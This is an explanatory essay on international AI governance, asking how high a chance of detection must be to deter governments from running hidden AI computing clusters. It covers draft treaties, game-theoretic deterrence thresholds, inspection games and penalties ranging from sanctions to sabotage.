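# How likely must detection be to deter hidden AI computing clusters?

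## What a hidden AI cluster is and why an agreement would need to find one

An artificial intelligence (AI) cluster is a group of specialised computer chips, sharing power and cooling, on which developers train and run AI models. A hidden AI cluster is one that a party to an international agreement was required to declare but did not. No such agreement exists as of late 2026, but researchers have drafted some because they fear that AI systems will soon take over AI research and improve faster than anyone can check them. As in arms control, a government could sign such an agreement, stop the forbidden work at every site its rivals know about, and continue it at a secret one.

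A declared site is a data center that a government has reported to the other parties and opened to their checks. A covert project is prohibited research done in secret. It can use a hidden cluster or chips that its organisers divert from approved work at a declared site.

### AI compute and its scale

AI compute means the specialised chips together with the buildings and power that serve them. To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Researchers measure that arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single calculations. Running the finished model takes more of the same chips. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development, and wrote in a 2025 report that capabilities grow predictably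 with the compute and energy used in training. Anthropic had a stake in these claims, because it was arguing for export controls in the first text and for faster American construction in the second.

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an AI chip sold by the American company Nvidia. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, forecast that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the United States at 14.3 million chips and China at 4.6 million at the end of 2025, without adjusting for differences in computing power.

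A hidden cluster might, for example, contain 10,000 H100s and draw roughly 10 megawatts. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, it would fill a little over 300 racks, which by a rough estimate would fit in one warehouse hall with the cooling plant outside. The chips would cost about 300 million dollars at 2025 prices, which is a large purchase for a company but a small one for a major state. They would make up 0.01% of the chip stock forecast for the end of 2027. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the power needs of a very large national AI project at 7.4 gigawatts, more than 700 times as much as this cluster would draw.

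### Why the proposals regulate chips

AI research uses compute for more than the final training run. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards the early creation of superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, say experiments are the usual bottleneck. A researcher may have dozens of promising ideas and can only find out which are good by testing them, often by training many small models. AI systems that do the research add to the demand for chips, because they run on the same hardware as their experiments.

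The strength of this constraint is open to dispute. The same MIRI post cites an early study in which about two-thirds of the recent advances in AI methods it examined had been developed and tested with less computing power than 16 H100s supply, so limits on chips would have blocked only about a third. According to the post, however, many ideas can be confirmed only by testing them at scale, which the study did not address. If so, a small secret laboratory could produce ideas but would need a cluster to find out which of them work in a large model.

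The case for controlling chips anyway is mostly practical. Running 10,000 chips takes a building, a grid connection and a seller, whereas an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Few companies can supply that seller. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. China is an exception, as MIRI's staff acknowledge, because it has its own supply chain. Small devices are much harder to govern. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to any detailed regulation of mobile AI in weapons.

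### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, for decades if necessary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but not for smaller ones. The upper limit is strict even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or violations harder to detect, though people could keep using existing models.

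Under the agreement, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to declare them and keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would trace existing chips through supply records, mandatory reports, power consumption, informants and inspections, and would track new chips from the factory. Penalties would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a violator's AI development.

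The figure of 16 makes sense given how long so few chips would need to reach the forbidden 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If each chip sustains half that rate, 16 of them would need about four years, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would need a little over two days.

These numbers would fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that pace, a job that once took 10,000 chips would take about 40. They would therefore restrict research as well as hardware, since otherwise the clusters that inspectors had to find would keep shrinking until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

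### AI 2040: Plan A

The other proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on it in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what the nonprofit recommends governments do, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, explained the terms in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The agreement mainly prohibits rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. AI development continues under a shared ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate, then pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts.

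Plan A requires more disclosure than the MIRI draft. Developers would publish what happens in their frontier training centers, including model designs and training methods, while data centers that serve customers would keep their privacy. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move them all to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. Kokotajlo's team thinks this is feasible because about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that a government could declare. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips.

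The proposals are not fully independent, since Kokotajlo commented on the MIRI draft before publication, but they would put a hidden cluster in quite different positions. Under the MIRI draft, declared AI development nearly stops, so a covert project could overtake it merely by making progress. Under Plan A, declared projects keep advancing with far more compute, and Plan A argues that a covert project could not keep up. That advantage requires a much larger stock of chips in the world, which the parties could use for forbidden research if the deal collapsed. Plan A therefore includes ways to destroy data centers built after the agreement.

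Both groups expect some chips to go unmonitored. MIRI's post guesses that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and says that nobody knows the true figure. Plan A expects to miss 1.5 percent, which would be 1.5 million H100-equivalents out of a forecast stock of 100 million. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. Plan A's figures support this, since missing only 1.5 percent could leave enough chips for 150 clusters of 10,000.

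Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A's data centers, which are deliberately easy to destroy, could invite preemption, seizure or sabotage, or be destroyed quickly during a false alarm. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that unrestricted researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and that rules about giant data centers would then no longer help. If the commenter is right, a covert project might need so few chips that no search could find them. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but it stops well short of the publishing restrictions the commenter wants.

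### Where governments stand

No government has adopted either proposal. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement is missing, and Plan A puts the chance of its own proposal, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. The White House accord on AI of September 2026 is voluntary.

After President Trump received President Xi at the White House in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both official texts. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses the term AI and gives the date as "in November". Both describe the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

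The latest sign of movement came on 10 November, when the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An exchange of views and an alert line do not commit either government to declare its chips or admit inspectors, so every figure for how well an AI agreement would detect cheating is a model, an estimate or a comparison with some other treaty.

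### Declared sites and undeclared ones

If governments signed such an agreement, they would need to check whether each declared data center obeys the rules and whether undeclared data centers exist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, treats these as separate goals, and most of the technology it reviews serves only the first. Security features inside a chip can log its work, network taps can record the data that passes between chips, and sensors can compare a building's power use with the work its operators have reported. Somebody has to install or inspect all of these at a known address.

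To find a hidden cluster, Baker and colleagues rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Satellite images and public records can supplement these methods. They rate the effectiveness of all three main methods as unclear. Their study covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, so it leaves out a secret cluster of 100 chips, which is six times what the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored facilities.

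Good monitoring of declared sites indirectly helps the search for hidden ones, because it makes diverting chips riskier and leaves a covert project with fewer places to work. But it can't show whether a rival has an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues expect each of the two powers to assume that the other is hiding chips. A government that believes this has a reason to hide some of its own, even if it would have preferred that both sides comply. An agreement that could not ease this suspicion might therefore fail even if neither side cheated at the start.

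The parties to an agreement can hope to make a government expect to lose by building a hidden cluster, though nobody proposes a search thorough enough to find every one. Whether the government expects to lose depends on its chance of being caught, the penalty it would face and the time its researchers would need to succeed. A modest chance of being caught might be enough to deter it if the penalty is severe and the research slow. But if a few months of secret work could bring an irreversible advantage, even a high chance might not be enough.

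## The detection probability at which cheating stops paying

In the simplest model, a government considering a hidden cluster faces three outcomes. If it complies with the agreement, its payoff is 0. If it cheats undetected, it gains G. If it cheats and the other parties catch it, it loses L. G and L are measured relative to complying, so L includes the benefits of the agreement that the government would forfeit as well as any punishment.

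### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the other parties catch a cheater. The government then gains G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average cheating is worth:

(1 − p)G − pL

Complying pays at least as well when this sum is zero or less. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives G ≤ p(G + L), and dividing by G + L gives:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which complying leaves a would-be cheater at least as well off as cheating. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general, but in terms of the chance of missing a violation, which must stay below 1 / (1 + d/b), where d is the cheater's gain and b is the cheater's loss from sanctions.

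Three invented cases show how far the threshold can move.

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 67% |
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 900 | 92% |

Only the ratio of L to G matters, so the units are arbitrary. If a cheater stands to gain 100 or lose 50, the detection probability must be at least two in three to deter cheating. If the loss is 900, one in ten is enough, because a 90% chance of gaining 100 offsets a 10% chance of losing 900. If the gain rises to 10,000 and the loss stays at 900, the detection probability must be about 92%. A government might value success that highly if it expected a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that its rivals could no longer undo it or punish the leader.

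The value of G should reflect the chance that an undetected project fails. A government that puts its chance of technical success at one in ten should count a prize of 10,000 as 1,000, which lowers the threshold from 92% to 53%. It should also allow for the chance that its project ends in disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models cheating on an agreement backed by security features in AI chips. In its model, if the chance of an AI catastrophe is high enough, a state won't cheat, however likely it is to win. The paper dismisses this result as obviously unrealistic, because a state that was almost sure to win could give up part of its lead to make its project safer.

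### The formula's assumptions

The formula treats governments as risk-neutral, meaning they value a sure payoff of 90 the same as a 90% chance of 100. Real governments may not reason this way. If a cautious government counts losses double, the threshold for a gain of 100 and a loss of 50 falls from 67% to 50%. A government that believes it is losing the AI race might cheat even when the chance of detection is well above the threshold.

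The formula also assumes a single violation. A government that makes five separate attempts, each with an independent 10% risk of detection, has a 41% chance of being caught at least once, but it may keep what it gained before then. In von Stengel's model (*Recursive Inspection Games*, 2014), a violator can divert nuclear material several times, collects a reward for each success, and may earn the largest reward when it has enough for a bomb.

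Deterrence also depends on the government not underestimating p. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, a government that faces a 20% risk of detection should expect to lose 100 on average by cheating. If it believes the risk is only 5%, it expects to gain 50 and goes ahead. Monitoring can therefore be good at catching cheaters and still fail to deter governments that underestimate it.

Finally, the formula leaves out false accusations. If the other parties sometimes accuse a government that has complied, complying is worth less than 0, and Avenhaus shows that the required detection probability rises.

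The formula treats cheating as all or nothing, as does *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, where the agreement also collapses as soon as anyone detects a violation. In practice, conduct would range from refusing a particular inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data center. According to the paper, how such borderline cases are handled could decide whether an agreement survives, but including them probably would not overturn its main findings.

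Some governments would behave the same way whatever the chance of detection. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides treaty partners into three types. Compliers keep the treaty without any monitoring, violators cheat despite any available monitoring, and "deterrables" would prefer to cheat but can be dissuaded. He finds that an inspector should design its monitoring around deterrence only if the partner is likely enough to be deterrable. Otherwise the inspector does better to take the partner's conduct as given and weigh the evidence accordingly.

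Weissenberger's model also shows why aiming for exactly the threshold is risky. The inspector's expected payoff drops abruptly where deterrence fails, so a small error can do great harm, and he considers it natural to keep a margin. Suppose planners estimate a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, which puts the threshold at 10%, and build monitoring that catches 12% of cheaters. If the gain is really 200, the threshold is 18%, and a cheater gains 68 on average.

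Even when the threshold is exact, meeting it makes cheating unattractive but not necessarily likely to fail. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements, a 32% chance of detection within the available time is enough to deter cheating, although a secret breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time.

### Effective detection probability

In the formula, p has to be the effective detection probability, because spotting a suspicious building in satellite images does not by itself stop a violation. This is the chance that somebody notices the violation, the other parties confirm it, and they respond before it succeeds.

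Suppose, using invented figures, the other parties have a 70% chance of noticing a hidden cluster, perhaps through an informant or an unexplained power line. If they notice it, they have an 80% chance of confirming what it is. If they confirm it, they have a 60% chance of agreeing on a response and carrying it out in time. The effective detection probability is the product of the three, 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%. That is enough to deter a cheater who would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 900 if caught, but only about half the probability needed if the loss is 50.

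In this example, faster diplomacy would help more than better sensors. Always noticing the cheating would raise the combined probability from 34% to 48%, while always responding in time would raise it to 56%. To reach the 92% needed against a prize of 10,000, the other parties would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each of the three steps.

Studies of AI verification tend to focus on noticing and confirming violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection. It lists as a limitation that it does not specify what response would follow or what that response would need to deter cheating. A detection rate from such a study is an upper limit on p.

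The detection probability p also depends on the standard of proof that governments adopt, as well as on their sensors. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, said that American intelligence rated a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a treaty violation as high confidence, 10 to 50% as low and 0 to 10% as very low. By the formula, a "low confidence" system would deter a cheater who stood to lose nine times what it could gain. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports these categories but argues that no single number can describe a monitoring system, because evidence comes in degrees and an inspector who accused everyone on the slightest suspicion would never miss a violation.

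O'Neill adds that better monitoring can make evidence of cheating harder to interpret, because a rival that knows about the monitoring is less inclined to cheat. If a sign is 10 times as likely to appear when a rival is cheating as when it is not, an inspector who initially saw a 30% chance of cheating should raise that to 81% after seeing the sign. If better monitoring increases the ratio to 15 but deterrence lowers the inspector's initial estimate to 5%, the same sign raises the estimate only to 44%. Under an AI agreement, this could slow the step from noticing a cluster to confirming it, because officials would doubt that a rival had dared to build one.

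Baker and colleagues reason that a monitoring system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheater chooses the route on which it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would catch 80% of governments that diverted chips at declared sites but only 34% of those that built hidden clusters, p is 34%, and better checks at declared sites would not raise it. This may not hold if the route with the lowest risk of detection is too expensive, or if a government spreads small violations over several routes, which could make detection more or less likely.

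### Inspection games

So far p has been fixed, but in practice it depends on how often the other parties look, and they may look less if they expect compliance. Inspection games model this interaction. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party, the inspectee, is keeping a legal obligation that it might profit from breaking.

The first models came out of Cold War arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for RAND, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on weapons production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) report in *Inspection games in arms control* that research centred on a test ban until about 1968, then on accounting for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation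 Treaty, and after 1985 on agreements covering missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons.

A version of Dresher's game with two months and one inspection shows the basic difficulty. Suppose the inspectee gains 1 from a successful violation, loses 1 if caught, gets 0 for complying, and can see whether the inspector has already come. If the inspector always came in the first month, the inspectee would cheat in the second, and if the inspector always waited, the inspectee would cheat in the first. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should come in the first month one time in three. If the inspectee cheats at once, it succeeds two times in three and is caught one time in three, for an average gain of one-third. If it waits, it gains 1 in the one case in three where the inspector has already come, and otherwise complies, so its average gain is again one-third.

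Neither strategy fully deters cheating, because the inspector has too few inspections for the time it must cover. An AI agreement might give each party a small yearly quota of challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspect sites). If a party used up its quota early, its rival could cheat for the rest of the year without risking an inspection.

Even an inspector free to search at any time might not prevent all cheating. In the table below, a monitoring government decides whether to search for a hidden cluster in a rival's territory, while the rival decides whether to build one. Neither knows the other's choice. Searching reduces the monitor's payoff by 90 and always finds any cluster that exists. A cluster reduces the monitor's payoff by 100 if it is found and by 1,000 if it is not. As before, the rival gains 100 if its cluster goes undetected and loses 900 if it is found. Each cell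 lists the monitor's payoff first and the rival's second.

| | Rival complies | Rival builds a hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor searches | −90, 0 | −190, −900 |
| Monitor does not search | 0, 0 | −1,000, +100 |

No cell is stable. If the rival complies, the monitor would rather save the cost of searching. If the monitor does not search, the rival would rather cheat. If the rival cheats, the monitor would rather search, and if the monitor searches, the rival would rather comply. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own, both sides choose at random. The monitor searches 10% of the time, the threshold for a gain of 100 and a loss of 900, so the rival expects the same from cheating as from complying. The rival cheats 10% of the time, because at that rate the monitor loses 100 on average whether it searches or not.

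Each side's behaviour in this equilibrium depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the rival's loss from 900 to 1,900 halves the monitor's searches to 5% and leaves cheating at 10%, while halving the cost of a search halves the cheating. Avenhaus finds the same pattern in ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In his model, inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without paying depends on the cost of each check. He reports that Munich's actual figures roughly match the predicted rate of checks.

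*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) finds that when monitoring sometimes fails, governments will use verification technology less often the better it is. The table shows the same pattern. If a search found only 34% of hidden clusters, the monitor would have to search about 30% of the time to give the rival a 10% risk of being caught, compared with 10% of the time with a perfect search. The number of inspections is therefore a poor measure of how well an agreement is working.

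### Announcing inspections in advance

The rival in the table cheats because it knows that the monitor will be tempted not to search. The monitor can remove this temptation by announcing in advance that it will search at random, for example 11% of the time. If the rival believes the announcement, it expects to lose 10 on average by cheating, so it complies. The monitor then loses 9.9 on average from searching, instead of 100 from the rival's cheating. The rival is no worse off, since its expected payoff was already 0.

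*A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) relies on an asymmetry between the two sides. The inspector can openly announce how often it will inspect, but the other side cannot openly threaten to cheat because it has already promised to comply. Game theorists now call this arrangement inspector leadership.

*Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares a game in which inspector and inspectee choose at the same time with one in which the inspector first announces a strategy and credibly commits to it. The first game has three possible equilibria, and compliance is not certain in any of them. In the second, the inspector can deter violations with certainty, and in general the result is better for at least one side and worse for neither. This works only if an inspection is likely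 enough to detect a violation. In terms of the table, a monitor whose searches find 34% of hidden clusters could not reach a threshold of 67% even if it committed to searching all the time.

Von Stengel extends the result to inspections spread over time. An inspector that commits itself inspects exactly as often as one that does not, but the inspectee complies as long as any inspections remain. Once they run out, the inspectee cheats at every opportunity, so commitment does not solve the problem of a quota that runs out too soon.

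The weak point of all these results is the assumption that the inspector can commit credibly. Weissenberger notes that an inspector who has induced compliance is tempted to stop inspecting, because inspections then use resources and find nothing. If the rival expects this, the game reverts to the version in which both sides move simultaneously. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector could use a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the rival can verify. A published procedure can also serve as a commitment. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) assume that the inspector tells the inspectee its procedures in advance, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the inspectee then complies.

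For an AI agreement, this suggests a public lottery to decide which declared data centers inspectors visit each month. Hidden clusters are harder, because Baker and colleagues expect the search for them to rely heavily on national intelligence agencies. An agency cannot let a rival audit how often it looks for secret sites without revealing its methods and perhaps its sources, so the rival must guess, and a government inclined to cheat may guess too low. The parties could commit more firmly to what happens after a discovery, for example by agreeing beforehand which evidence entitles them to an inspection and how soon it must take place. This would also make them more likely to confirm a violation and respond in time.

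Officials and political scientists have often criticised game theorists for assuming that a state might violate a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain or lose by violating the treaty.

### Dividing a fixed inspection effort

Inspectors rarely have enough people or equipment to watch everyone closely. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) ask how an inspector with fixed resources should divide them between two independent inspectees. Their motivating case was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear activities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The best split depends on how quickly extra effort raises the chance of detection.

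The first inspection teams sent to a country sometimes add more to the chance of detection than later ones. Suppose an agency has ten teams to inspect two countries, and five teams have a 50% chance of catching a country that cheats, while ten have a 60% chance. The agency should split the teams evenly, so that each country faces a 50% risk of being caught. If it sent all ten to one country chosen at random, each country would face only a 30% risk, half of 60%.

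The opposite holds when a small effort achieves almost nothing. Suppose five teams have a 10% chance of detecting a hidden cluster and ten teams have a 60% chance. Splitting ten teams evenly between two countries gives each country a 10% risk of being caught, while sending all ten to one country chosen at random gives each a 30% risk. A cheater who would gain 100 if undetected and lose 300 if caught is deterred when the risk exceeds 25%, so only the random choice would deter both countries. It works as long as neither country learns which one the agency has picked before deciding whether to cheat.

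It is unclear which case fits the search for hidden clusters. Satellite images of the largest power connections might reveal the most obvious candidates first, which would favour spreading the effort. Tracing smuggled chips through shell companies might reveal nothing until analysts had traced most of the chain, which would favour concentrating the effort.

Within a country, the inspector faces one opponent who can choose among several ways to cheat. Avenhaus reports that inspection effort should be greatest where a violation would be most profitable, and that violations will concentrate there too. Suppose that a government would gain 100 by diverting chips at a declared site or 1,000 by building a hidden cluster, and would lose 900 if caught doing either. Cheating stops paying at a detection probability of 10% for diversion and 53% for the hidden cluster. An inspector that achieved 30% on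 both would deter diversion but not the hidden cluster, so it should move effort from declared sites to the search for hidden ones.

Political bargaining could hinder such adjustments. The United States and China might insist on equal quotas, because neither would want to accept more inspections than the other. Avenhaus and Kilgour conclude that fixing the distribution of inspections in advance can waste a significant part of the effort. In the example where small efforts achieve almost nothing, an equal split would cut each country's risk of getting caught from 30% to 10%.

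## Whether heavy penalties can make up for weak detection

A heavier penalty lowers the deterrence threshold, so governments that expect to miss most hidden clusters could try to compensate by threatening more. Rearranging the condition p ≥ G / (G + L) gives the smallest loss that deters a cheater at a given effective detection probability:

L ≥ G(1 − p) / p

| Effective detection probability (p) | Loss needed if the gain is 100 | Loss needed if the gain is 10,000 |
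|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 | 9,990,000 |

On paper, some penalty is large enough for any probability above zero.

### Becker's case for rare detection

The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its classic form in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. He asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how hard it should punish them. He looked for the policy that minimizes the total of the harm from offences, the cost of police and courts, and the cost of punishment.

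Suppose offenders are risk-neutral, so they respond only to the expected punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. If the state halves the chance and doubles the punishment, people commit as many offences as before, but the state needs fewer police officers and judges. The same reasoning applies at each new level, so the cheapest policy is to convict very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of a severe punishment then deters them more than a larger chance of a milder one with the same expected value.

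For an AI agreement, Becker's punishment corresponds to G + L, the difference between a violator's payoff if it escapes detection and its payoff if it is caught. With a gain of 100, raising the loss from 900 to 1,900 doubles that difference and halves the detection probability needed for deterrence from 10% to 5%. Heavier penalties are attractive because monitoring costs money and exposes secrets every year, while a threat that works never has to be carried out.

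Becker did not think real states should take this argument to its extreme. Judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high, so a harsher law can lower the chance of punishment. He notes that English law in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries prescribed death for many lesser crimes, but the courts seldom carried it out. Punishments also differ in how much they harm society. A fine moves money from one person to others, so society loses little overall, while a prison sentence hurts both the prisoner and the taxpayers who pay for the guards. No court can fine a great power, and most of the penalties available against one would, like prison, burden others as well as the country being punished.

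Penalties also have a ceiling. Polinsky and Shavell's *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* credits Becker with showing that the best fine for a risk-neutral offender equals everything the offender owns. A government's losses are limited too, and it may believe it has little to lose. Suppose again that, compared with complying, a government would gain 100 by cheating undetected and lose 900 if caught. If it then suspects its rival of cheating and values its own compliance 300 less, cheating undetected becomes 400 better than complying, and getting caught only 600 worse. The detection probability needed to deter it rises from 10% to 40%, although the outcomes of cheating haven't changed.

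### Iklé's question

Becker could assume that a convicted offender is punished, because courts punish routinely. Between states, the injured government decides after a violation whether punishing it is worth the trouble. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this the central problem of arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for RAND, Ikle (1960) reasoned that the risk of detection deters only those who also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He put the question to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article about a proposed ban on nuclear tests, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article at length and asks how well it had aged.

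Iklé thought most of the possible consequences for violators were weak. He considered world opinion powerless, partly because the public soon forgets. He expected economic and political sanctions to frighten cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and thought the injured government might drop them to protect policies that seemed more important than punishing a past violation. He doubted that sanctions would work at all without military measures behind them.

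Iklé divided the military measures into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative measure, such as resuming nuclear tests, brings back the situation that would have existed without the treaty. He described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula, the cheater then loses only what the treaty was worth to it. If a government barely preferred signing to not signing, that loss might be 20, compared with a possible gain of 100, and the threshold would be 83%.

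Punitive measures go further. The injured government treats the violation as proof of hostile intent, gives up on negotiated restraint and builds up its forces, which may leave the violator militarily worse off than if it had complied. Iklé thought this a better deterrent but a demanding one, because the government making the threat must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of higher defence spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

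Roberts found that by 2001 governments had more tools, including specialised treaty bodies and better-designed sanctions, but that the problem had hardly changed. Governments hesitate, he writes, partly because treaty partners who are not directly threatened have little wish to take on the burden of enforcement. East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's violations, for example, and Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's. Governments may also find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Washington had made this easier by making accusations it could not prove to its allies, such as the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

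One of his reasons for optimism would not apply to AI. The worst violators of his day were isolated states, which the major powers could in principle confront together. Under an agreement between the United States and China, enforcement would depend on both governments cooperating, and one of them would also have the best chance of building a dangerous hidden cluster. Roberts describes the UN Security Council as the last resort for several weapons treaties, and both countries hold a veto there.

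Because of this hesitation, a harsher threat can deter less than a milder one. Suppose a government would gain 100 from a hidden cluster unless other parties found it and acted in time. They could threaten sanctions that would impose a further loss of 300, and the government thinks there is an 80% chance that they would follow through. Or they could threaten an attack that would impose a further loss of 4,900, but the government thinks there is only a 2% chance that they would carry it out. The sanctions deter if the chance of finding and confirming the cluster is at least 31%. The attack deters only if the cluster is certain to be found and confirmed. To deter as well as the sanctions, the attack would have to seem more than 6% likely to the government.

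### Penalties short of force

The simplest penalty for a hidden AI cluster is to end the agreement and resume the race. This needs no vote or coalition, but it also hurts the punisher. A government might fear extinction from superintelligence, as MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) do in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. If it restarted its own projects, it would bring back the danger it had signed the agreement to avoid, and the violator would know this. The threat is most convincing when the violator values the agreement highly and the punisher could do without it. The punisher must also still be able to catch up, which depends on how far ahead secret research has taken the violator.

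Sanctions don't expose the punisher to that danger. But Blandford (2011) writes in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* that direct sanctions for breaking international law are rare, so whether a state gains by complying often depends on a vague estimate of how much a bad reputation would hurt it. Legal scholars usually measure that harm by the future treaties that other states would keep the violator out of. A government that expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence has little reason to care about future treaties. Blandford suggests that a violation can do more harm by leading other states to see the violator as a security threat, which is close to Iklé's idea that cheating reveals hostile intent.

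Cutting off the supply of chips seems better matched to the offence, since so few companies make them, but it would work slowly. The violator would keep the chips it already had. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect unmonitored chips to wear out with use, but they know of no good estimate of how long that takes. A covert project that needs a year would probably be unaffected. The United States could also threaten China with an embargo far more easily than China could threaten the United States, because most of the supply chain lies in the United States and countries friendly to it. As China's own chip industry grew, an embargo would hurt it less.

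MIRI's staff expect governments to go much further than this if they come to fear superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They imagine leaders telling a reluctant country that they will do almost anything to stop it, including destroying its AI infrastructure and accepting the risk of military retaliation. They call the resulting inspections "verification at gunpoint". Leaders this afraid would make credible threats and would be unlikely to cheat. A government that doubts the danger is more likely to cheat, and the others must convince it that they believe in the danger if they are to deter it.

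### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal would rely on force without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which they model on nuclear deterrence. Each power threatens to disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, so that neither tries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attack. To keep the standoff stable, the proposal includes clear warnings about what would trigger each step, data centers located far from cities, and some openness about what happens inside them.

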